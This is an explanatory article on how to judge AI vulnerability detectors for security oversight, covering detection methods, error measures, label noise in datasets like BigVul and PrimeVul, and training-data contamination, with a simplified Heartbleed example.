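# Can AI vulnerability detectors be trusted for security oversight? How to judge one

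## What AI vulnerability detectors do and what oversight asks of them

An AI vulnerability detector reads source code and reports security flaws in it. It may be a small classifier trained on labelled examples, a prompted language model, or an agent that works through a whole codebase. Each report that a particular piece of code is vulnerable is called a finding, and it is a candidate until somebody confirms it. Developers run detectors on code written by people and, increasingly, by other AI systems. Detectors come up in discussions of oversight because AI can produce code faster than people can read it, and a detector might do some of the reading.

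As of late 2026, detectors find real flaws in large numbers, even in software that experts have examined for decades. An OpenAI model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) gives the example of the Firefox browser, in which Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. The findings take work to sort. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open source projects. OpenSSF also warns developers that a single run of an AI system will probably miss flaws that later runs would find.

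### Vulnerabilities, patches and the catalogues

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of software flaws, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Deleting the second line of the C function below creates a vulnerability. The result is a simplified version of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014.

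```c
void answer(const char *text, size_t received, uint16_t claimed) {
    if (claimed > received) return;   /* the patch adds this line */
    char reply[65536];
    memcpy(reply, text, claimed);     /* copy as many bytes as the sender claims */
    send_back(reply, claimed);
}
```

The function answers an "are you still there?" message by sending the message's text back. The sender supplies the text and a number that should be its length. Without the check, a sender who transmits four bytes and claims 65,535 gets the four bytes back, followed by whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, possibly including private keys. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. This one is a single line, and the real one was only a few lines long (Wheeler, 2014, *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*). A line that rejected only claims of exactly 65,535 would stop one attack but leave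 the flaw in place. Wheeler's later guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, says more generally that blocking an exploit is not a full repair.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of mistake. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. The similarly named Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists particular vulnerabilities in particular products, each with its own identifier and a descriptive record. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160, and the record in NIST's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail* gives the affected OpenSSL versions, the effect of an attack and the source files involved. Sources classify Heartbleed differently. MITRE's *CWE-126* lists it as an example of a buffer over-read, which is a read past the end of a block of memory. *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), from Spain's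 cybersecurity institute INCIBE, files it under CWE-125, the broader category that includes CWE-126. Both classifications are reasonable, but a test that required an exact match on category would mark one of them wrong.

Deciding whether something is a vulnerability also takes judgement. Under the CVE rules, an insecure default setting should normally count, but one that is well documented and widely known may not. A flaw with no effect on security should not count. The code unit alone does not always settle the question either. If every caller of `answer` had already checked `claimed`, the version without the second line would contain a weakness but no vulnerability. A piece of code's context is everything outside it that determines whether an attacker can exploit it.

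### How the tools look for flaws

Rule-based static analysis searches code, without running it, for dangerous patterns that experts have written down. The pattern often connects a source, where outside data enters the program, to a sink, an operation that is unsafe on unchecked data. In `answer`, the number `claimed` comes from a source and `memcpy` is the sink. CodeQL, a widely used tool, turns a program into a database and runs queries over it, while Semgrep matches patterns in the code's syntax. Such tools depend heavily on their rules. Eight days after Heartbleed became public, Lippert (2014) explained in *Heartbleed and static analysis* that Coverity's commercial analyser did not yet detect defects like it; the company soon shipped a new rule that did. In tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reported in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, CodeQL by default found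 3 of 50 known memory leaks, cases where a program claims memory and never releases it. It found 28 once the researchers supplied the functions that each project uses to claim and release memory.

Fuzzing does run the program, feeding it enormous numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for something bad, usually a crash. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, which is the method's great strength. But fuzzing can miss flaws that have no visible symptom. Over-reads typically do not crash a program, so by Wheeler's account, fuzzing as people ordinarily practised it could not find Heartbleed. AddressSanitizer, a compiler option, addresses this by making a program stop when it touches memory it should not. In 2015 Hanno Böck showed that a fuzzer combined with AddressSanitizer could find Heartbleed in six hours on ordinary hardware. Neither fuzzing nor rule-based analysis needs AI,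 but systems that use AI include components from both.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of following set rules. Harer, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Automated software vulnerability detection with machine learning*, built an early one for C and C++. Their software broke each function into tokens, replaced the variable names with generic ones and passed the result to a model that scored how likely the function was to contain a bug. The user then picks a threshold score for flagging functions, and a lower threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. Harer and colleagues knew of no collection of real code with confirmed labels that was big enough for training, so they ran a static analyser over their functions and labelled whatever it flagged as "buggy". Their classifier therefore learned to predict another tool's output, and code with a real flaw that the analyser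 had missed counted as good.

A general language model can be used without that training. Someone pastes in code and asks whether it is vulnerable, and the model can draw on what it has learned about programming and security, so it needs neither a hand-written rule nor a labelled set for the task. Most tools of this sort examine one function or a smaller fragment. Li and colleagues argue that so little context, together with simple prompts, makes invented flaws and inconsistent answers more likely. A model given only the unpatched `answer` can notice the missing check but cannot tell whether the callers already made it.

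Code-reading agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, can open files, search a repository, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. The software around the model is called the harness. It provides files, tools, repeated attempts and checking steps, and the same model can get quite different results in different harnesses. Li and colleagues tested both agents on 110 known flaws in C and C++ projects. Codex found 66 and Claude Code found 65, while the better of two specialised AI pipelines found 2 on the same test. Both agents missed a leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines, apparently because their text searches didn't find the project's own function for allocating memory. The study used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so its counts apply to agents from earlier in 2026.

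### Four outcomes and six measures

However a detector works, each piece of code it reviews falls into one of four categories. Suppose a detector reviews 250 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable. The prevalence, or share of code that is vulnerable, is 4%.

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 8 caught (true positives, TP) | 12 false alarms (false positives, FP) | 20 |
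| Detector passes it | 2 missed (false negatives, FN) | 228 correctly passed (true negatives, TN) | 230 |
| Total | 10 | 240 | 250 |

All the usual measures come out of these four numbers.

| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of findings that are right | TP / (TP + FP) = 8/20 | 40% |
| False discovery rate | share of findings that are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) = 12/20 | 60% |
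| Recall | share of real vulnerabilities caught | TP / (TP + FN) = 8/10 | 80% |
| Miss rate | share of real vulnerabilities passed as safe | FN / (TP + FN) = 2/10 | 20% |
| False positive rate | share of safe code flagged | FP / (FP + TN) = 12/240 | 5% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) | 0.53 |

The list omits plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, because a tool can score well on it without detecting anything. A tool that passed everything unchecked would score 96%, higher than this detector's 94.4%.

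F1 avoids that trap because it ignores correctly passed code, but it hides a choice. It charges the same price for a false alarm as for a missed flaw, and hardly anyone who deploys a detector has equal costs for the two. The agents in Li and colleagues' test show what a single score can blur. Their recall was nearly identical, at 60% for Codex and 59% for Claude Code. Codex got there with 163 warnings and Claude Code with 244, which puts their precision at about 40% and 27%. (Both precision figures may be too low, since the scoring treated a warning in those files as false if it matched no known flaw, and some of those warnings could be real flaws that nobody had reported.)

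People often confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate. The false positive rate is the share of safe functions that the detector flags, here 12 of 240, or 5%. The false discovery rate is the share of findings that are false alarms, here 12 of 20, or 60%. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a 5% false positive rate even when most of the findings a reviewer has to check are wrong.

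Unlike the false positive rate, the false discovery rate also depends on how much of the code is vulnerable. If the same detector runs on 240 vulnerable and 240 safe functions, it still catches 80% of the vulnerable ones (192) and flags 5% of the safe ones (12). The false positive rate is unchanged, but the false discovery rate drops from 60% to about 6% because many more of the findings are real flaws. Harer and colleagues likewise observed of their own scores that precision can vary greatly with the balance of good and buggy code, while curves built from the false positive rate and recall do not.

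Careful researchers sometimes use these terms loosely too. In their second test, on current open source projects, Li and colleagues correctly defined the false discovery rate as false warnings divided by all sampled warnings. They counted 5,896 false warnings out of 6,442, or 92%. Codex did most of the labelling, and people checked samples of it. The total combines AI-based and traditional tools, whose rates varied widely, and the best tool on C and C++ had a rate of only 9%. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers refer to high "false positive rates", but those can't be calculated without counting the safe code that the tools didn't flag, which they never did.

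### Two claims, and the uses that rest on them

A detector's output supports two kinds of claim. One is "this finding is right". The other is "no finding means the code is safe".

An example can establish the first. Christopher Celi of NIST, the US standards agency, ran a vulnerable version of OpenSSL with AddressSanitizer switched on and sent it a malicious request. The program stopped and reported an attempt to read 65,535 bytes. This shows that the over-read exists, even if the tool that pointed to it was wrong about everything else. People may still dispute how serious a flaw is, or whether an attacker could reach it in practice.

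No number of examples can establish the second claim. Nearly 1,000 repaired flaws in the Linux kernel support the first claim nearly 1,000 times, but they provide no evidence about the next one. A single missed flaw is enough to refute the second claim, as Heartbleed did for a whole generation of tools. A core OpenSSL developer reviewed and accepted the change that introduced the bug. Many tools routinely examined OpenSSL, and several were built to look for this type of mistake, yet the bug stayed in released versions for two years. AI has not by default made the absence of a report more informative. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test by Echo in which three models raised 121 potential issues, 100 of which were each reported by just one model.

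Testing every possible input is impractical even for a simple program. Wheeler gives the example of a program that adds two 64-bit numbers. It has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, and trying them all on a fast processor would take about 13.5 sextillion years. Some analysis tools are guaranteed to find every flaw of a given kind, but according to Wheeler they can need a lot of human help on existing programs, and most tools in common use come with no such guarantee. The second claim therefore has to rest on an estimate of the detector's miss rate, which is based on its record on other code.

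How much this matters depends on the detector's job. A detector used as an adviser reports its findings to a person who decides what to do with them. Anthropic's free scanner for open source projects, for example, sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). This role requires only the first claim. A wrong finding wastes the maintainer's time, and a missed flaw leaves the project no worse off, as long as nobody skips their own review because the scan found nothing.

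A filter reviews another tool's warnings and discards some of them. In IRIS, one of the systems that Li and colleagues tested, a language model first labels a project's sources and sinks, CodeQL searches for paths between them, and the model then re-examines the flagged paths to remove false alarms. Discarding a warning amounts to making the second claim, that the flagged code is safe. OpenSSF advises developers to find and validate vulnerabilities in separate steps, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real ones.

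A gate either blocks a proposed code change or lets it into the product. When it blocks a change, it relies on the first claim, and a developer whose change is wrongly blocked will soon object. When it lets a change through, it relies on the second claim, and nobody objects if that claim is wrong. A human reviewer, a fuzzer or a test suite may still catch the flaw later.

A sole reviewer has no such backup. If the detector from the table were the sole reviewer, its owner could truthfully report that 99% of the functions it passed were safe (228 of 230). But 96% of all the functions were safe before the detector ran, and 2 of the 10 vulnerable ones would be in the product with nobody else due to look at them.

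## Check whether the test's labels are right

Measuring a detector's precision and recall requires knowing which functions are vulnerable. A test set labels each function "vulnerable" or "safe", and the scorer compares the detector's output with those labels. Wrong labels are known as label noise, and the most widely used test sets contain a lot of it.

Labeling code by having experts read it is slow, so researchers mostly take their labels from patches. Developers record each change to a project as a commit, a set of edits with a short message. If a commit fixed a vulnerability, the code before it was vulnerable, and the vulnerability was probably in the functions that the commit edited.

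### From patches to labels

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 53 used at least one of the datasets BigVul, Devign and ReVeal. They then examined BigVul, Devign and a newer dataset, DiverseVul. The three they examined consist of functions from real projects, mostly in C.

For *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) started with commits from four projects, including the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg. They kept only commits whose message contained a security-related keyword such as "injection". Four security researchers then spent about 600 hours sorting these by hand into commits that fix a vulnerability and commits that don't. Each function that a commit modified, in its version from before the change, took the commit's label without the researchers judging it individually.

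BigVul is built from patches linked from CVE Details, a public database of vulnerabilities. Any function that a patch changed is labelled vulnerable, and every other function in the same files is labelled safe. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) reports that the dataset has 188,636 functions, about 6% of them labelled vulnerable.

To build *DiverseVul*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) collected commits from two websites that track security issues. Discussions there also mention commits that caused a flaw, so the team excluded links from comments containing words like "introduced" and reviewed by hand the commits that changed ten or more functions. They then labeled the functions in the usual way, counting the old version of each changed function as vulnerable, and the new version and the unchanged functions around it as safe. This produced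 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 safe functions.

So in all three datasets, a function is labeled "vulnerable" if it was edited by a commit that somebody took for a security fix. For example, one commit to zstd, a compression library from Facebook, changed four functions. One gained a missing check on the size of an output buffer, and the other three gained only logging calls for debugging. BigVul labels all four vulnerable. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran the library from before and after the commit on an input designed to overflow the buffer. The old version wrote one byte past the end, and the new version returned an error. The bad write came from the function that gained the check. The other three ran without fault, so only one of the four labels was right.

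### How many labels are wrong

Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of the three datasets. Two security researchers independently read the commit behind each function, plus the CVE report where there was one, and decided whether the function was the source of a vulnerability. They agreed on 82% of the 300 functions. Two people deciding at random would have agreed on about half, so Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64, which is substantial agreement on the usual scale. Even with the patch in front of them, the two specialists disagreed on nearly one function in five, and they settled those cases by discussion.

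Only 47 of the 100 Devign functions turned out to be vulnerable, 39 of the BigVul functions and 65 of the DiverseVul functions. The researchers could not decide on three of the Devign functions. The wrong labels had three causes:

| Why the label was wrong | Devign | BigVul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit was not a security fix | 27 (54%) | 13 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
| The function changed only to fit the repair elsewhere | 19 (38%) | 29 (48%) | 23 (66%) |
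| The edit had nothing to do with the repair | 4 (8%) | 19 (31%) | 11 (31%) |
| All wrong labels | 50 | 61 | 35 |

The Heartbleed function `answer` can illustrate the middle row. If its developers had fixed it by adding a parameter for the buffer's size, they would also have had to edit every function that calls `answer` to pass the new value. All of those functions would then enter the dataset labeled as vulnerable.

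Devign's 27 bad commits are surprising, because Zhou and colleagues report 600 hours of sorting by hand. Risse and colleagues attribute the bad commits to selection by keywords alone, which contradicts that account. If both the account and the new verdicts are right, the hand sorting failed to remove many bad commits.

Croft and colleagues had earlier found fewer wrong labels in samples of 70, with 80% of the "vulnerable" labels correct in Devign and 54% in BigVul. Risse and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Croft's team checked safe labels too, but Croft's team say they checked only vulnerable ones. Risse's other suggestion, that the two teams used different definitions, is better supported. Croft's team asked whether the changed lines were functionally relevant to the reported vulnerability, and counted doubtful cases as correct, such as a function that only calls the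 flawed one. Risse's team accepted only the flawed function itself. Chance in sampling explains little of the gap for BigVul, because Zhang and Chen found that all 70 of Croft's BigVul functions were among Risse's 100. The teams gave the same verdict on 54 of them.

Chen and colleagues used even stricter criteria to check their own dataset, DiverseVul, and also rejected a label when the vulnerability was spread over several functions. They accepted 60% of DiverseVul's labels and 25% of BigVul's, though the BigVul percentages imply a sample of only about 32 functions.

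The looser definition is defensible if people use the detector for advice, since someone directed to a function that calls the flawed one may well find the flaw. But even by that definition, nearly half of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are wrong.

Zhang and Chen tested labels by running the code instead of just reading it. They did not take a sample, but had an AI agent check all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul (a later dataset with stricter rules). The agent rebuilt the old programs and tried to make each function fail. It confirmed a label only when a fault occurred and the evidence tied the fault to that function. A failed attack was not enough to reject a label, because the attack might have been a poor one. The agent also had to show that the suspect lines had run under a suitable attack, and explain from the source code why the function was not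 to blame. If it could neither confirm nor reject a label, the label stayed undecided.

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% right | – | 47% right | – |
| BigVul | 54% right | 25% right | 39% right | 40% confirmed, 43% rejected |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% right | 65% right | 56% confirmed, 11% rejected |
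| PrimeVul | – | – | – | 92% confirmed, 1% rejected |

Each of the AI agent's verdicts comes with a program that anyone can rerun, which eases the concern that using AI to check the answers for tests of AI is circular. The two authors also reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without seeing what it had decided, and supported at least 90% in every group. The standard for "confirmed" is generous, though. The function must contain a real defect, but that defect need not be the one in the CVE record or be reachable by an attacker.

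### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 functions, 100 labelled vulnerable and 900 labelled safe. Of the 100 "vulnerable" labels, 39 are right, as in Risse's BigVul sample, and 18 of the "safe" functions contain flaws that nobody has reported. The figure of 18 is plausible because Croft and colleagues cite earlier work that found at least twice as many unreported vulnerabilities as known ones in its dataset. The set then has 57 vulnerable functions.

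A perfect detector flags exactly those 57. A second detector, the copier, has learned to recognise the kind of function that security commits change, and flags exactly the 100 functions labelled vulnerable.

| | Precision as scored | Recall as scored | F1 as scored | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 39/57 = 68% | 39/100 = 39% | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Copier | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 39/100 = 39% | 39/57 = 68% |

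Anyone choosing by F1 would pick the copier. The perfect detector would appear to miss 61% of vulnerabilities, but all of those "misses" would be safe functions that it correctly passed.

For an imperfect detector, the recall that a test reports is roughly

reported recall = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

where *a* is the share of "vulnerable" labels that are right, *r* is the true recall and *f* is the false positive rate. A detector that catches 80% of real vulnerabilities and flags 5% of safe code would get 0.39 × 0.80 + 0.61 × 0.05, or about 34%. The formula assumes that the detector flags wrongly labelled functions no more often than other safe ones.

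That assumption fails for a classifier trained on the same kind of labels, which becomes more like the copier. Zhang and Chen tested one such classifier, LineVul, on BigVul. Against the original labels, it had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.81. When they scored the same trained model at the same threshold against the corrected labels, precision fell to 0.47, while recall was almost unchanged at 0.82. (They also dropped undecided functions from the test, so the two sets differ slightly.) Croft and colleagues had seen the same pattern with LineVul on their hand-checked samples, where precision on BigVul fell by half and recall did not change significantly.

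So a high score on BigVul's original labels is very weak evidence that a detector finds vulnerabilities, and a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't. Anyone shown either score should ask for the score on corrected labels.

### Ways to get better labels

One remedy is to filter commits more strictly. PrimeVul includes a changed function only if it was the only function its commit changed, or if the CVE description named it. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) puts the accuracy of PrimeVul's labels at 86% to 92%, which is consistent with Zhang and Chen's result. But the filter excludes flaws whose repair changed several functions unless the description names them, so recall on the remaining flaws may not carry over to more complex ones.

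Ouchebara and Dupont's own dataset, VulSpot, keeps more of these functions and grades each label by confidence. A label has high confidence if it meets PrimeVul's rule. It has medium confidence if the commit changed several files but changed only this function in its file. It has low confidence if the commit changed several functions in the file and its message names this one. About 81% of VulSpot's vulnerable C and C++ functions are in the high tier, and a tester can report results for each tier separately. But Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet audited the tiers by hand, so the accuracy of even the high-confidence labels has not been measured.

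Checking every function by hand produces accurate labels, but few of them. Ouchebara and Dupont cite 94% label accuracy for SVEN, a hand-curated set of 1,606 functions covering nine types of weakness. That is enough functions to test a detector on those nine types, but not to train one.

Language models can do some of the sorting. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how CleanVul's makers had a model rate each change from 0 to 4 for how likely it was to fix a vulnerability, which let them filter out test updates and tidying. The reported accuracy is 90.6% for CleanVul and 94% for TitanVul, another set that relies on a model's judgement. These figures are good, but if the detector under test is a similar model, it may make the same mistakes as the model that judged the data, and the test will count those mistakes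 as correct answers.

AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces Deception Benchmark, a set of 14,822 samples written for the purpose rather than taken from old patches. Much of the safe code in it looks dangerous. Several reviewers check each label without seeing one another's verdicts or the reasoning behind the label. Disagreements go to an adjudicator, who weighs the label's reasoning against the challenge, and people review whatever remains unresolved. The process repeats until reviewers contest fewer than 3% of the scored samples.

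AWS moves disputed samples to a pool that doesn't count towards the score, and never relabels them. A reviewer's challenge can be mistaken, and relabeling a sample because of a mistaken challenge would put a wrong answer into the test, while removing it only makes the test smaller. However, this rule tilts the test towards cases on which reviewers agree, so a detector's score is weak evidence of how it handles contestable ones.

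People then checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or some 290 of the 9,695 scored samples.

### How to audit a test set

A buyer or regulator can check a test set without relabelling all of it. The steps below are adapted from the audits by Risse, Croft, Chen and Zhang.

1. **Write down the definition first.** Decide whether a function counts as vulnerable if it only calls the flawed one, if it holds just part of the flaw, or if no attacker can reach it. The choice can move the result by 30 points, as Devign's 80% and 47% suggest.
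2. **Run the cheap checks on the whole set.** Search for "vulnerable" functions in which the fix changed only spaces; Chen and colleagues found that these made up 4% of the labels they sampled from DiverseVul. Then search for identical functions with opposite labels. Across BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, Zhang and Chen found that 10% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared somewhere as safe.
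3. **Draw at least 100 functions at random from those labelled vulnerable.**
4. **Have two people judge each one separately.** They should see the commit, the CVE record and the surrounding code, but not the detector's verdict. Risse's team needed more than 150 hours for 300 functions, so 100 will take 50 hours or more. Testing by execution could supplement the reading, and cost Zhang and Chen less than two dollars per function.
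5. **Report the agreement, and kappa with it.** Settle what discussion can settle. Set the rest aside, and say how many there were.
6. **Score the detector again on the labels that survive.**

The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dataset size. At 95% confidence it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of checked labels found to be right and *n* is the number checked.

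| Functions checked | Margin if about half the labels are right | Margin if about 90% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | ±12 points | ±7 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±3 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points |

A sample of 100 is therefore enough to tell BigVul from PrimeVul, but not CleanVul (90.6%) from TitanVul (94%). The new score from step 6 has a wider margin of error. If only 39 of the 100 functions are vulnerable, the detector's recall on them is uncertain by up to 16 points either way, and the auditor should sample more functions.

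Safe labels are harder to audit. If someone checked 100 of BigVul's "safe" functions and found nothing wrong, up to 3% of all its "safe" functions could still be vulnerable. That would be more than 5,000 functions, compared with about 4,300 correctly labelled vulnerable ones if Risse's 39% holds throughout the dataset. It is more useful for the two reviewers to check the functions that the detector flagged despite a "safe" label, or a random sample if there are too many. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real flaws, and counting those as true positives corrects the precision figure. This check won't find vulnerable functions that were labelled "safe" and not flagged.

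## Check whether the model has already seen the answers

Good labels don't help if the detector's training data included the test material or its answers, a problem researchers call contamination. For example, Heartbleed appears many times in the training data of any large language model. The model may flag the OpenSSL function because it recognises the code, and the test will count that as a detection.

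Contamination matters little if the goal is only to find real flaws, because the flaws a model memorized in training are also real. But a miss rate measured on memorized flaws will understate how often a gate misses flaws in practice, since it reviews new code that no training set contains.

### Copies and time travel

Developers train a classifier on one part of a dataset and test it on another. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared each vulnerable test function with the whole training set, ignoring formatting. In CVEfixes, a dataset collected from CVE records, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training set. The share was 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. DiverseVul's makers had already removed duplicates but missed copies that differed only in spacing.

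Splitting a dataset at random can also leak answers, a problem Ding and colleagues call time travel. A classifier may train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version. Developers also tend to fix a repeated mistake everywhere in one commit, so a random split puts some of those functions in the training set and near-identical ones in the test set. In real use, the classifier could train only on past code.

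Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, measured how much leaked test data can raise a score. They trained a small code model, CodeT5+, on three vulnerability datasets, then trained it again with a fifth of the test set mixed into the training data. F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11 and kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more of the test set.

### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to prevent both leaks. They merged BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, and left out Devign because many of its commits were unrelated to security. They stripped every space, tab and line break from each function and computed a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical text. They dropped any function whose hash was the same before and after a commit, since only its layout had changed, and kept one copy of functions that shared a hash. After they applied their stricter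 labelling rules, 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions remained.

They then sorted the functions by commit date. The oldest 80% became the training set, the next 10% was for tuning, and the newest 10% became the test set. Functions from the same commit always went into the same set.

The team trained five models on BigVul and tested them on both datasets, then trained them again on PrimeVul. The F1 scores were:

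| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CodeBERT | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| UniXcoder | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

StarCoder2, the best of them on BigVul, scored 0.68 there but only 0.03 on PrimeVul, and retraining raised that only to 0.18. Its plain accuracy rose slightly, from 96.2% on BigVul to 97.1% on PrimeVul, because nearly all of PrimeVul is safe code.

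PrimeVul also changed the labels and the prevalence of vulnerable functions, so leaks may not explain the whole fall. About 3% of its test functions are vulnerable, against about 6% in BigVul, which by itself lowers precision and F1. Ding and colleagues also measured recall with the threshold set so that a model flags at most 0.5% of safe code. This measure doesn't depend on prevalence, yet StarCoder2's recall still fell from 31% on BigVul to 10% when they trained and tested it on PrimeVul, so prevalence can't be the full explanation either.

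Exact copies probably explain only a small part of what is left. If BigVul behaves like the datasets that Evertz and colleagues tested, its copies raised F1 by roughly 0.05 to 0.07, compared with a fall of 0.50. The rest comes from some mixture of time travel, wrong labels and harder code, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### How models have done on the pairs

PrimeVul also matches 5,480 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and passes the repaired one. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right on average. GPT-4 got 12.9%, even when told to reason step by step, and it flagged both versions in more than half of the pairs.

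Newer models have not done much better when given only the function. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven of them on 200 of the pairs with a plain prompt, and the models scored between 7% and 18%.

Agents that can read the rest of the repository do better. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) used one agent to list suspicious statements in a function and a second to check each of them. The function counted as vulnerable if the second agent confirmed any. This method got 42% of 200 pairs right with Claude Opus 5.5, and between 23.5% and 29.5% with three other models. VulTriage, which gives GPT-4o extra descriptions of the code's structure, did best on this measure among the three earlier systems used for comparison, with 33.8%.

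| System | What it could read | Pairs tested | Pairs right | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | Function | 564 | 2.3% | Ding and colleagues |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | Function | 564 | 12.9% | Ding and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Function | 200 | 8% | Cichoń and Dmitruk |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Function | 200 | 9% | Cichoń and Dmitruk |
| Grok 4.3 | Function | 200 | 18% | Cichoń and Dmitruk |
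| VulTriage with GPT-4o | Function and structure | 435 | 33.8% | Pinzger and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5, two agents | Whole repository | 200 | 42% | Pinzger and colleagues |

The 42% score may understate how well Opus 5.5 detects flaws. It flagged both versions in 103 of the 200 pairs, and some of its complaints about repaired code concerned something other than the patched flaw. It scored 75.5% under a looser rule that requires a correct explanation of the original flaw but ignores unrelated complaints about the repaired version. Nobody checked whether those unrelated complaints were false alarms or other real flaws.

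*TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of PrimeVul's pairs right, far above all of these figures. A result this far from the others needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on it.

### Pretraining on the public record

Removing copies and splitting by date only prevents leaks within the data that the researchers control. A general language model has already been pretrained on a huge amount of text and code, and its developer seldom says exactly what was in it. Repositories, patches, CVE records and the blog posts explaining them are all public, so the model may have seen them during pretraining.

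Exposure to the test data is therefore hard to rule out. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 47 had or probably had a data leak. *OpenAnt* (2026) raises the same concern about Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark, two public collections of test programs. *RealVuln* (2026), which presents a test based on 26 public repositories, acknowledges that some or all of them were probably in the training data. PrimeVul is exposed too, since about two thirds of the flaws in Pinzger and colleagues' sample from it date from 2021 or 2022, before the training cutoff of every model they tested.

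Whether that exposure raises scores is a separate question, and several teams have tested it.

Evertz and colleagues tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could reproduce text from PrimeVul. They gave each model the first half of a commit message, along with the project's name and the commit's identifier, and asked for the rest. They did this for 100 messages, then did the same for 100 functions. No model reproduced any of them, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match, so these models had probably not memorised PrimeVul word for word. But a model can still benefit from having learned that a certain function in a certain project once had an overflow, even if it can't reproduce the text.

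Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, compared old flaws with new ones. They prepared 834 samples of vulnerable and repaired Linux kernel code, 628 from CVEs up to 2024 and 206 from 2025. Eight models averaged 44.3% on the older samples and 44.7% on the newer ones, and none of them moved by more than 5 points. (The averages are below 50% because a refusal to answer counted as wrong.)

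The null result is clear, but the detectors were weak. The best of the eight scored 52%, and most were small models. Their training cutoffs ranged from 2022 to early 2025, so many of the "old" flaws were new to some models.

Zibaeirad and Vieira also trained three models on public vulnerability datasets, and again found no consistent advantage on CVEs that the training data contained. One reason is that a dataset can include a CVE without its vulnerable function. In all eight overlaps that they verified in one dataset, training had shown the model only safe functions from the same fix. (They estimate that 84% of all the overlapping samples were useless for memorising, but the counts they give add up to less than half.)

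Two other comparisons had similar results. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) added CVEs dated after the models' training and found no significant difference in how often the models reasoned wrongly. *PentestEval* (2025) found no consistent advantage on older flaws, but it covers penetration testing, where a model attacks a system instead of reviewing its code.

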